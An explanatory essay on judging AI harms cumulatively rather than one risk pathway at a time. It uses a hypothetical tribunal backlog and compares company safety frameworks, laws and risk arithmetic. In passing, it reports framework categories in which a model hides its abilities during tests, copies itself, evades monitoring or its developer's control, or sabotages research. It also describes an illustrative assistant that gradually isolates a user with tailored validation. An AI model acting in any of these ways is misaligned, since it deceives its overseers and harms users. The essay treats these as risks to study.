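# Assessing AI Harms Cumulatively Rather Than One Risk Pathway at a Time

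## Risk pathways and cumulative harm: the basic ideas

Cumulative assessment of AI harms means judging an AI system's effects together with those of other systems and pressures that affect the same people or institutions. Developers and outside evaluators usually study one danger at a time instead, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system, and decide for each whether a given system is safe enough. Environmental regulators have worked with cumulative effects since the 1970s, because many small discharges, each lawful, can together ruin a river. The idea is newer in AI, and how much it would add is an open question.

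In a hypothetical case, a tribunal hears appeals from people whom the state has refused disability benefits. Its judges can decide 200 appeals a week, and about 150 arrive. Over one year, four companies launch AI services that help people appeal. One is an app that drafts appeals, one translates official letters into plain language, one is case software for advice charities, and one is a general chatbot that has become good at forms. Each service passes a safety review covering weapons, hacking, privacy and false legal advice. One company also checks the effect on the tribunal and finds that its product will add about 20 appeals a week, bringing the total to about 170, which the judges can handle. The other three services also add about 20 each, so the same check would have cleared them. With all four running, about 230 appeals arrive each week and the backlog grows by about 30. After a year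 at that rate, it reaches about 1,560 cases, nearly eight weeks' work for the judges, and people with good claims wait that much longer for their money.

None of the four reviews contains an error. The services also do good, since many of the extra appeals come from people who had a right to appeal and would otherwise have given up. The British charity mySociety argues in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that public bodies often ration their services by friction: some people who might object to a planning application or write to their representative don't, because it takes time or seems to need expertise. Language models make both tasks easier.

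Something like this may already be happening. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or outside observers attributed a surge of requests to AI. Officials made the attribution in 58 cases, and the largest group, with 19 cases, was justice and legal services. In Britain, the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) responds to staff reports that freedom-of-information requests are becoming more numerous and complex, and that some misquote the law. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how common such surges are or how far AI agents cause them. A surge that an official blames on AI could also come from one popular chatbot, in which case it would not show the combined effect of several services.

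### The vocabulary of risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Many analysts multiply the two, so that a one per cent chance of an accident that would kill 500 people counts as five expected deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to a 1975 American study of reactor safety and lists four other technical meanings, including the unwanted event itself. This ambiguity matters because someone who thinks of risks as events will list events and leave out the tribunal's backlog, which becomes serious without any particular event. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about AI generally, arguing that harm that builds up over many uses may lack a focal point such as an outbreak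 or a nuclear exchange.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, like a wet floor. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a model's capabilities as the hazard in many AI cases, since the same knowledge of biology can be used for medicine or weapons. A risk pathway is the chain of causes that leads from an AI system to one kind of harm, and assessors treat each chain as a unit. Chin's pathway for weapons of mass destruction has three main links: a model with the relevant capabilities, the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and mass injury and death. Laying out the chain helps assessors see where to break it, for instance by controlling the reagents an attacker would need. This is a major practical advantage of assessing risks by pathway, and any alternative method has to match it.

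A threat model describes how someone could exploit a system's weaknesses, or how the system could otherwise do damage. Chin prefers the term "risk pathways" because "threat" implies an attacker, and some AI risks don't involve one. There is no attacker at the tribunal, for example, where claimants, charities and companies all behave reasonably.

A threshold is a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers some action once a system exceeds it. Thresholds are the core of a frontier safety framework, the published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what level it must act, and how. These written limits differ from actual limits, such as the 200 appeals that the judges can decide. Engineers leave a margin between the two, and commonly build bridges to bear two or three times the greatest load they expect. Such a margin covers much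 of what separate assessment leaves out. For example, a bridge with a safety factor of three will stand even if the engineer left buses out of the expected load. The tribunal also had a margin of 50 appeals a week, which was enough for any two of the services.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Chin defines a catastrophic risk, a lower threshold, as harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A slow tribunal causes far less harm than either. The tribunal case doesn't help settle the separate dispute over whether many such failures could add up to an existential catastrophe or whether it would have to come from a single event.

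### Four ways to miss a harm

A cumulative effect is the combined effect of an action and other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Assessors who examine one risk pathway at a time could miss a harmful cumulative effect in four ways.

Aggregate harm is harm that becomes serious only when many contributions add up. Ten passengers can overload a lift that carries 600 kilograms, though none of them is too heavy alone. Ecologists know this kind of harm well. Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, recounts how almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 because hundreds of small tracts were converted, without anyone planning the overall loss. Odum took the phrase "the tyranny of small decisions" from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose own example was the passenger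 railway to Ithaca, New York. Residents chose the car, the plane or the bus one trip at a time until the trains stopped, although most of them would have preferred to keep the service. Odum thought that asking the public directly would probably have saved the marshes too, but he cites no survey to support that.

Harms can also interact, so that their combined size differs from the sum of what each would cause alone. Alcohol and sleeping pills, for example, worsen each other's effects. Suppose the drafting app also makes appeals longer, so that the judges get through 180 a week instead of 200. If the app were the only new service, 170 appeals would arrive each week and the judges would still keep up. With all four services running, the longer appeals raise the weekly growth of the backlog from 30 cases to 50. Li and colleagues give examples from everyday use of AI. Details a person shares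 for separate tasks can reveal more in combination, and an answer can seem more credible when it is repeated.

Interactions can also reduce harm. Software that sorted appeals by urgency would ease the pressure on the worst-off claimants, so an assessor who merely added up burdens would overstate the harm. Safeguards depend on one another as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in the same factory hall, each of which fails one time in a thousand. All three would fail together one time in a billion if their failures were independent, but the actual risk is higher because one fire can destroy all of them.

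The baseline, which is the state of the world against which an assessor measures an added effect, can move. A man who gains a kilo a year, and compares his weight each January only with the January before, never sees a large gain. When a fifth service reaches the tribunal's area, 230 appeals a week are already normal. Its developer can truthfully report that the backlog already existed and that the new product will add one or two cases. Some AI companies reason similarly when they judge a model by its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Marginal risk is a fair measure of what one release changes, but it leaves out how bad the overall situation has become.

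A harm may also be on nobody's list. Flatmates who each clean only their own room can leave the staircase filthy for years. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009) is a letter to Queen Elizabeth II, who had asked why nobody had noticed the credit crunch coming. Besley and Hennessy wrote that one major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but that risk calculations mostly covered slices of financial activity. Everyone "seemed to be doing their own job properly", and the result was a set of imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". The letter summarises a round-table discussion, so it is more testimony than research. It also complicates the lesson, because many people did foresee a crisis, and the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England had both issued warnings. A harm can be on somebody's list and still go unaddressed if that person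 lacks the power or the will to act.

A developer can add a missing risk to its list without considering cumulative effects, and doing so would not have saved the tribunal. Even if all four companies had listed appeal delays, each would still have found 170 appeals, below the limit of 200. Someone had to add the effects of the four services together to see that they would exceed the limit.

### Harms that only look cumulative

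A long causal chain is still one pathway. In Chin's example, AI automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. An assessor who stops at unemployment will miss the instability, but needs only to follow the same chain further, because there are no other contributions to add. Chin distinguishes such second-order effects from non-linear pathways, in which small failures interact or feed back on themselves, as when a minor disruption brings down a tightly optimised supply chain. Non-linear pathways, unlike second-order effects, overlap with cumulative harm.

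People also mistake slow harm from one pathway for cumulative harm. A single leaking pipe may take ten years to rot a floor. Li and colleagues describe an AI version as an illustration, not a finding. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted, and over many sessions the assistant keeps validating that account in terms increasingly tailored to the user. Each reply may be acceptable, so a reviewer who scores replies one at a time will pass them all. A reviewer who followed the same user and assistant for six months could see the harm without knowing about any other product.

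Li and colleagues do call this accumulative risk, because they count the repetition of one system's interactions. The disagreement is about which unit to assess. The harm is cumulative if assessors pass or fail individual replies, but it is a slow harm from a single source if they pass or fail whole systems and watch each for long enough. The tribunal's problem, by contrast, would not show up in the records of any one service, however long the reviewer watched. It also need not develop slowly, since the judges would have fallen behind at once if the four launches had come in the same week.

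A harm is cumulative when several causes contribute to it, not simply when it has many victims. When thieves steal ten million people's records from one company, the victims are many but the cause is one. Rachel Thomas (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, writes of the "cumulative costs" to a public that spends ever more time on hold with automated bureaucracies. If one agency's telephone system is to blame, the wasted hours all come from a single pathway, but if every agency installs such a system and people who depend on several of them lose whole days, the harm is cumulative as well as widespread. The harm at the tribunal is cumulative because four causes affect the same institution.

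### Three claims in one question

Does separate assessment miss cumulative harm? The question runs together three claims, and they need different evidence.

An invented case is enough to show that separate assessment can miss such harms, because the claim is only about what is possible. Not much follows from this, since any method of assessment can miss something.

Whether separate assessment misses such harms is an empirical question. To show that it does, researchers would have to find a real harm, show that several contributions together produced it, and show that separate reviews passed each one or would have. For the 84 surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected, they would need to find out which services people used, how many requests each service added, and what its developer had checked. Li and colleagues give three reasons why such work is hard. A gradual change leaves no single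 output to inspect. Causes run in both directions, since an assistant may isolate a user and an isolated user may turn to an assistant. Researchers must also choose an outcome, a period and a baseline before they can measure anything. Li and colleagues rightly insist that these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent, but the difficulties do not establish the risk either. Their paper is a position paper and reports no new measurements of an effect.

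Cumulative assessment may not do better than separate assessment, even if separate assessment misses a great deal. To protect the tribunal, someone would have had to collect launch plans and usage forecasts from four competitors, accept the errors in those forecasts, and decide which company should hold back. False alarms would have delayed services that help people claim money the state owes them. Strengthening the tribunal is a cheaper alternative. Schmitz and colleagues judge from precedent that government responses will probably stop most flooding, although the quickest ones, such as fees, often make public services harder to reach for some of the people who need them. The value of cumulative assessment therefore depends heavily on response capacity, which is society's ability to notice, contain and recover from harms. A forecast made a year ahead would have helped very little if the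 tribunal can hire judges or simplify its forms within a few months, but it would have been worth a lot of effort if new judges take five years to appoint and train.

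## How current AI safety frameworks divide up risk

Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that assess risks separately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver. A central element is the capability threshold, the point at which a specific ability would make a model dangerous enough to need new protections. Developers using this approach must first decide which abilities to watch, and that choice largely determines which harms they will notice.

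### One risk from start to finish

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which capabilities to track most closely. It looks for those that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Skill in biology and chemistry qualifies, for example, because a model that can guide a student through laboratory work might also help someone make a weapon.

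OpenAI then describes how capable a model must be before special rules apply. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

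OpenAI's staff test models during development and before release. They try to draw out everything a model can do, since a weak test would miss abilities that users might find later. For biological and chemical risks, they concentrate on biology and apply the results to the whole category, because biological threats could be worse than chemical ones.

The results determine the safeguards. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have strong protections against misuse in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

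OpenAI follows the same steps for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research), but the safeguards differ. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls, while one that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs protection against its own possible misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company.

### Three companies' lists

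Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow a broadly similar procedure but have chosen different risks.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Covered |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Covered |
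| AI that undermines human control | Under research | Threshold | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | No threshold | Covered |

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons that people with basic training might make and one for novel weapons that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage the organisations using them. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

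Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company chooses which threats to focus on. Anthropic looks for threats that are both highly damaging and likely, and in which AI plays a clear role beyond what other technologies and background conditions contribute. It also checks each scenario against history, so a kind of attack that has rarely done much damage ranks lower unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It gives more weight to threats that are hard to spot early and respond to.

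Requiring AI to have a clear role in a harm makes cumulative harms especially easy to miss. Most of the appeals at the tribunal in the previous section had nothing to do with AI, so an assessor looking for a danger that AI clearly creates would probably have blamed the delay on understaffing.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from what the company calls high-impact capabilities. Since the first version in 2024, the company has identified the main foreseeable paths by which a model could do severe damage, then set a threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of them. The April 2026 version merges the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out. There is a good case for joining them, since a model that does much of its developer's research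 has the best opportunity to sabotage it. The merger also shows that companies choose the boundaries between domains and can redraw them.

The differences in the table also show that the companies' lists are judgements about priorities, not a settled catalogue of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The three companies have access to much the same evidence, but they disagree about whether cyberattacks need a threshold and whether manipulation belongs on the list.

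### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

OpenAI's criteria for a tracked risk are stricter than Anthropic's because a risk has to meet all five. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarises them: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion, which OpenAI adopted in April 2025 with version 2 of the framework, is still part of the policy. Version 2 remains the latest, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

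A harm passes this test if people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, or if it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it. A slow harm can therefore pass if it is irreversible, as a gradual loss of human control over AI would be if nobody could regain control. The test excludes only harms that are both gradual and repairable. The tribunal's backlog is one of these, because it grows over months and extra judges would clear it. It would also fall far short of the severity test.

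This is a sensible way to prioritize risks, because a developer has less need to prevent a harm in advance if society can repair it as it develops. But a harm counts as remediable if a remedy is feasible, whether or not anyone applies it. The criterion is also applied to one harm at a time. A government could probably clear a tribunal backlog, deal with a wave of fraud, or retrain workers who had lost their jobs, so each problem would count as remediable. If all three came in the same year and needed the same money and officials, some of the repairs might not happen. The criterion would miss harms that can be remedied individually but not together.

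The other criteria narrow the list further. A risk is measurable only if some test of the model closely tracks the potential harm. OpenAI could test how well a model drafts an appeal, but no such test would show how many people will use three rival products. A risk is plausible only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from a capability to a severe harm, and that pathway is harder to identify when the harm has many partial causes. A risk is "net new" if nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of 2021, but OpenAI also counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker.

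Manipulation is the most prominent risk that OpenAI has removed from its list. The company tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) pointed out that version 2 no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk. The new criteria may explain the change, since political persuasion usually works slowly, but it is debatable whether a society could undo the effects.

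In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the policy covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list, "Research Categories", which covers areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for the first list. It is working on better threat models and tests for them. The five categories all concern what a single model might do: act for long periods without direction, hide its abilities during tests, copy itself, undermine its safeguards, or help with nuclear or radiological weapons. Neither list covers harms that arise from the combined use of many products.

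### The definitions in law

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The two American laws define catastrophe more narrowly than the companies do in some respects, while the European rules are much broader.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;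 carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition covers only harm from a "single incident", so it leaves out small, separate harms that add up to a disaster. Suppose AI agents working for unrelated users commit 15,000 separate thefts of $100,000 each. The total loss is $1.5 billion, but no single theft comes near the limit. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would be hard to do the same for crimes that had nothing in common except the model. The definition does allow for a disaster with several causes, because a model needs only to contribute materially to the harm. A developer therefore can't escape the definition by pointing out that a terrorist group also had other help.

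The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least a billion dollars of damage. The harm had to come through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime. That text had no single-incident rule, so someone could have argued for adding separate harms together. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely adopts California's definition, including the words "single incident".

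The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary means for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory developing the most capable models must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
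- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories to the Code must also look for other systemic risks. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then work out which are systemic, drawing on sources outside their own testing such as market analyses, records of past incidents and forecasts. An annex describes characteristics that can make a risk systemic. One is "compounding or cascading", meaning that the risk could trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction. High speed and difficulty of reversal also count towards a risk being systemic, but neither is required. A slow, reversible risk can therefore qualify under the Code, although it can't be tracked under OpenAI's framework.

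The Code has already changed what companies write down. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. The framework covers the Code's four risks, including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its voluntary policy a year earlier.

Even so, the Code would probably not have protected the tribunal. It applies to risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the European market, and a queue at one tribunal meets neither condition. If public bodies across Europe fell behind at once, that might qualify, and a developer could then add it to its list of risks. The developer would still be assessing only its own model, though. The Code considers how one risk can compound another, but it has no procedure for adding up several companies' contributions to the same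 risk.

### Why developers keep risks apart

Measurement is the most practical reason for assessing risks separately. A developer can give a model a set of biology problems and compare the result with a written threshold, and an outsider can check the work. OpenAI describes its tracked categories as areas where it has mature evaluations. Even a threshold for one ability can be very hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold for the combined condition of courts, labour markets and public debate would be even harder to define.

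Developers can also end up focusing on the risks that are easiest to test. Anthropic believes that automated research in energy, robotics or weapons development could threaten international security, but for now its evaluations cover only AI research, partly because it considers AI research easier to assess. That is a fair reason to start there, but it doesn't show which kind of research is most dangerous.

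Different risks also need different experts and safeguards. A biologist can judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen, but may know little about how a model could insert a hidden flaw into its developer's code. Anthropic's main protection against weapons is classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. To protect against sabotage, it relies on monitoring its own internal systems and checking its models for dangerous goals. A safeguard designed for every risk at once could block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic has hesitated to extend its classifiers to all the uses that might contribute to novel weapons, because this could hold back useful research in the life sciences. By assessing that pathway separately, the company could see how much the extra protection would reduce the risk and how much research it would hinder.

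Separate pathways make it clearer who has to act, because a company is responsible for responding when its own model crosses a threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's recent history shows how easily this clarity can be lost. Its earlier policies committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pausing development if it couldn't. In the rewrite of February 2026, it reasoned that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that the world could end up less safe if one paused while less careful ones carried on. It therefore turned many of the old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. This cumulative reasoning may well be correct, but it led to weaker commitments. When many developers contribute to a harm, each has an excuse to do less about it, and anyone who wants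 developers to think cumulatively has to explain how to prevent this.

Developers also want to put the worst outcomes first. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that the results often carry over to other risks. Security is the best example, since preventing the theft of a model makes every kind of misuse by would-be thieves harder, including kinds the company never thought of. And if engineered pandemics are the greatest danger, it would be a serious loss for a specialist in biological weapons to spend half the year studying tribunals. This argument assumes that the worst outcomes will come through the pathways on the list. If a catastrophe could also build up from many smaller harms, ranking risks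 by how much damage each would do alone would put those harms near the bottom.

### The charge of risk fragmentation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh criticizes current AI safety frameworks for "risk fragmentation". She argues that developers assess each severe risk in isolation and so overlook how risks interact and build on one another.

OpenAI and Anthropic both deal explicitly with some interactions between risks. OpenAI warns that a model that is good at hacking and can act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, which "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". If a model has dangerous abilities in any tracked category and can also act autonomously, OpenAI may require a separate report on safeguards against misalignment. Anthropic notes that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly.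 It also defines sabotage partly by its effect on other risks. In the February report, it gives priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of another catastrophe, for instance by at least 50 per cent of its previous level.

In nearly all of these passages, one ability of a model disables the protections against other dangers or makes those dangers arrive sooner. This is probably the most important kind of interaction for a developer to consider, since a failure of monitoring would undermine every other assessment it makes. It is also the easiest kind to fit into a framework based on pathways, because the developer can treat the disabling ability as one more pathway. The frameworks provide much less guidance on separate harms that weaken the same outside institution.

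Current frameworks address aggregate harm in a few places. In its research category for models that copy themselves and acquire resources, OpenAI includes illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, so a long series of minor crimes by one system could count. SB 53 is narrower because it covers only harm from a single incident. Anthropic's February report goes further than OpenAI's category. For each threat, it estimates both the marginal risk from Anthropic's own models and the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's work may speed up other developers, who might copy its methods or attract more investment because of its success. Anthropic calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk.

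The criticism that frameworks assess risks separately is much stronger when applied to the final decision. Anthropic's policy requires an overall assessment of risk as well as one for each threat. In February the company rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage and known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty. Overall, it judged risks to be "low for each of our priority threat models", with the caveat about acceleration. This repeats the four ratings without combining them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a threshold for a combination of abilities that each fall short of their own thresholds. A model just below OpenAI's High level in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement would trigger none of the safeguards attached to that level, even though it might be more worrying than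 a model just above it in one category and weak in the rest.

Anthropic also allows different outside reviewers to examine different sections of a risk report according to their expertise, provided that at least one reviewer sees each section. This lets specialists review each section, but there may be no outsider who considers the sections together. Within the company, however, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve the complete report, and at least 200 employees receive it without redactions.

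It is also hard to know whether a list of pathways is complete. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out to defend eight claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. This is better than leaving the assumption unstated, because critics can challenge it directly. A similar argument for the whole policy would have to explain why a few threat models are enough to cover everything Anthropic counts as catastrophic. The company defines the term broadly, to include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A slow breakdown of courts, markets and public services would fit that definition but would not trigger any of the four thresholds.

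Anthropic responds that the policy is only one part of its safety work. Its researchers also study AI's effects on the labour market and other parts of society, so the company may well notice a slow harm of this kind. But the policy does not specify what this research would have to find before Anthropic must change a model or delay its release.

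## How separate risks combine

In its February report, Anthropic rated four dangers and then gave an overall verdict that repeated the four ratings. To merge such ratings into one figure, an assessor needs some simple arithmetic, which supports combined assessment in some cases and separate assessment in others. The assessor also needs several facts about how the dangers are related, and these are much harder to find.

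### At least one catastrophe

Suppose ten risk pathways each have a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe this decade, and that they are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the others. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 990 avoid catastrophe from the first pathway. Because the pathways are independent, 99 per cent of those 990 also avoid it from the second, which leaves about 980. After all ten pathways, about 904 futures remain. Catastrophe therefore occurs in about 96 of the 1,000 futures, or 9.6 per cent.

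In general, if pathway i ends in catastrophe with probability pᵢ, the chance of escaping it is 1 − pᵢ. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance of escaping all n pathways is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

P(at least one) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply the terms for all the pathways. Adding the ten risks would give 10 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. The error is small when the risks are small, but for ten pathways at 10 per cent each, addition gives 100 per cent and the formula gives 65 per cent.

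This is the basic mathematical case for assessing risks together. A reviewer who passes any pathway with a risk below 2 per cent would pass all ten and accept a total risk of nearly five times that limit, even if every individual estimate was correct.

### Common causes

The 9.6 per cent figure assumes that the ten catastrophes are independent. If they always occur together or not at all, the total is only 1 per cent, because any future with one of them has all ten. If no two can occur in the same future, the total is the full 10 per cent, because there is no double counting to correct.

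Real pathways probably fall somewhere in between, because they share causes. Suppose a major war has a 10 per cent chance of breaking out. During a war, each pathway has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and in peacetime it has none. Each pathway still has a 1 per cent chance overall, so ten specialists working separately would report the same figures as before. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 6.5 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance of war and, if war breaks out, a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten pathways ends in catastrophe.

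| How ten 1% risks are related | At least one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Never occur together | 10% | 0% |
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Occur only during a war | 6.5% | 2.6% |
| Always occur together | 1% | 1% |

The war lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by about a third and makes it six times as likely that two or more will coincide. Whether this is better overall depends on the kind of harm. For extinction, the "at least one" column matters because it can happen only once. For harms from which a society could recover if they came singly, the "two or more" column may matter more. It may also matter more for safeguards that back one another up, like the factory's safety valves, because the danger is that they all fail at once.

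A common cause can also raise the total if the separate estimates left it out. In the table, the specialists' estimates of 1 per cent already allow for war. If they instead assumed peacetime, and a war would raise each risk from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, then the actual risk from each pathway is 1.9 per cent and the total is about 15 per cent. An assessor who finds a common cause therefore has to check whether the separate estimates already include it.

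### When one risk dominates

The best arithmetic argument for separate assessment is that risks are rarely equal. If one pathway has a 5 per cent risk, nine others have 0.1 per cent each, and all ten are independent, the total is about 5.9 per cent. A developer who studied only the largest pathway would have found most of the danger. Dependence between the pathways hardly matters, since the total must be between 5 and 5.9 per cent. Eliminating the large risk would leave 0.9 per cent, while eliminating all nine small ones would leave 5 per cent, so a company with a limited number of specialists should assign them to the large one.

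This argument gives developers a good reason to rank risks by severity and likelihood, but it holds only if the small risks are few and actually small. A hundred independent pathways at 0.1 per cent each would total 9.5 per cent, more than the large one. If the nine small pathways were really at 1 per cent each, they would total 8.6 per cent. A low estimate for a pathway that nobody has studied is weak evidence that the risk is low.

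The best-known attempt at a combined total is in *The Precipice* (2020), where the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These are personal estimates, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". Ord can combine the risks into one total because, as *Total existential risk* explains, his method assumes that existential catastrophes differ in probability but not in severity. That assumption is reasonable when every outcome destroys humanity's future, but it would fail for a list that included both extinction and fraud.

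AI is by far the largest risk on Ord's list, but the others aren't negligible. If AI risk disappeared and the other risks were independent of it, the total would fall from about 17 per cent to about 7. Anyone who accepts these numbers has good reason to work on AI first, but not to ignore the rest. Ord suggests that when risks are equally easy to reduce, the world should divide its resources among them in proportion to their contribution to the total. This is of limited use in practice, because some risks are much easier to reduce than others.

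Ord also points out that work on one large risk is worth more if somebody else deals with the others. If humanity faces two independent risks of 50 per cent, its chance of survival is 25 per cent. Removing one risk adds 25 percentage points, and then removing the other adds 50. The effect almost vanishes when all the risks are small, as Ord notes, so it gives little reason to reconsider a list of pathways that each carry a risk of 1 per cent or less.

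Ord's treatment of war is more relevant to AI frameworks. Ord classes war between great powers as a "risk factor", something that makes other catastrophes more likely, rather than listing it among the main existential risks. He guesses that about a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight. That is more than one and a half percentage points, well above his figure for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. Someone assessing pathways one at a time could estimate each correctly and still not notice that preventing a war would reduce the risk from all of them.

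### Harms that come in amounts

The calculations so far treat a catastrophe as something that either occurs or doesn't. But most harms vary in size, and for these it is useful to compare the harm two causes do together with the sum of the harms each would do alone. If H(A) is the harm from cause A, then harms combine additively when H(A and B) = H(A) + H(B), synergistically when the combined harm is greater than the sum, and antagonistically when it is smaller.

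Suppose a flood alone would cost a town £10 million and a power cut alone £4 million. If both happen together and the total is £14 million, the harms are additive. If the power cut stops the pumps and the total rises to £20 million, the harms are synergistic. If the power cut mostly closes shops that the flood has already closed, the total might be only £11 million, and the harms are antagonistic.

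When a country's capacity to respond is limited, several crises together can do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose three crises each require 40 per cent of that capacity. The country can handle any two at once, but all three require 120 per cent, so it falls short by 20 per cent of its capacity. If the harm consists of unmet needs, any one or two of these crises cause none, while all three together cause a lot.

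By the definition above, this is synergy, since 20 is greater than 0 + 0 + 0. Yet none of the crises makes another one worse, and their demands on the responders simply add up. Whether the crises appear to interact therefore depends on whether an assessor measures load or harm. To predict the shortfall, the assessor has to add the loads before comparing the total with the limit. Adding the harms that each crisis would cause alone gives zero, and so does checking the crises in pairs.

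The tribunal's backlog arose in the same way, since each new service used 40 per cent of the judges' spare capacity.

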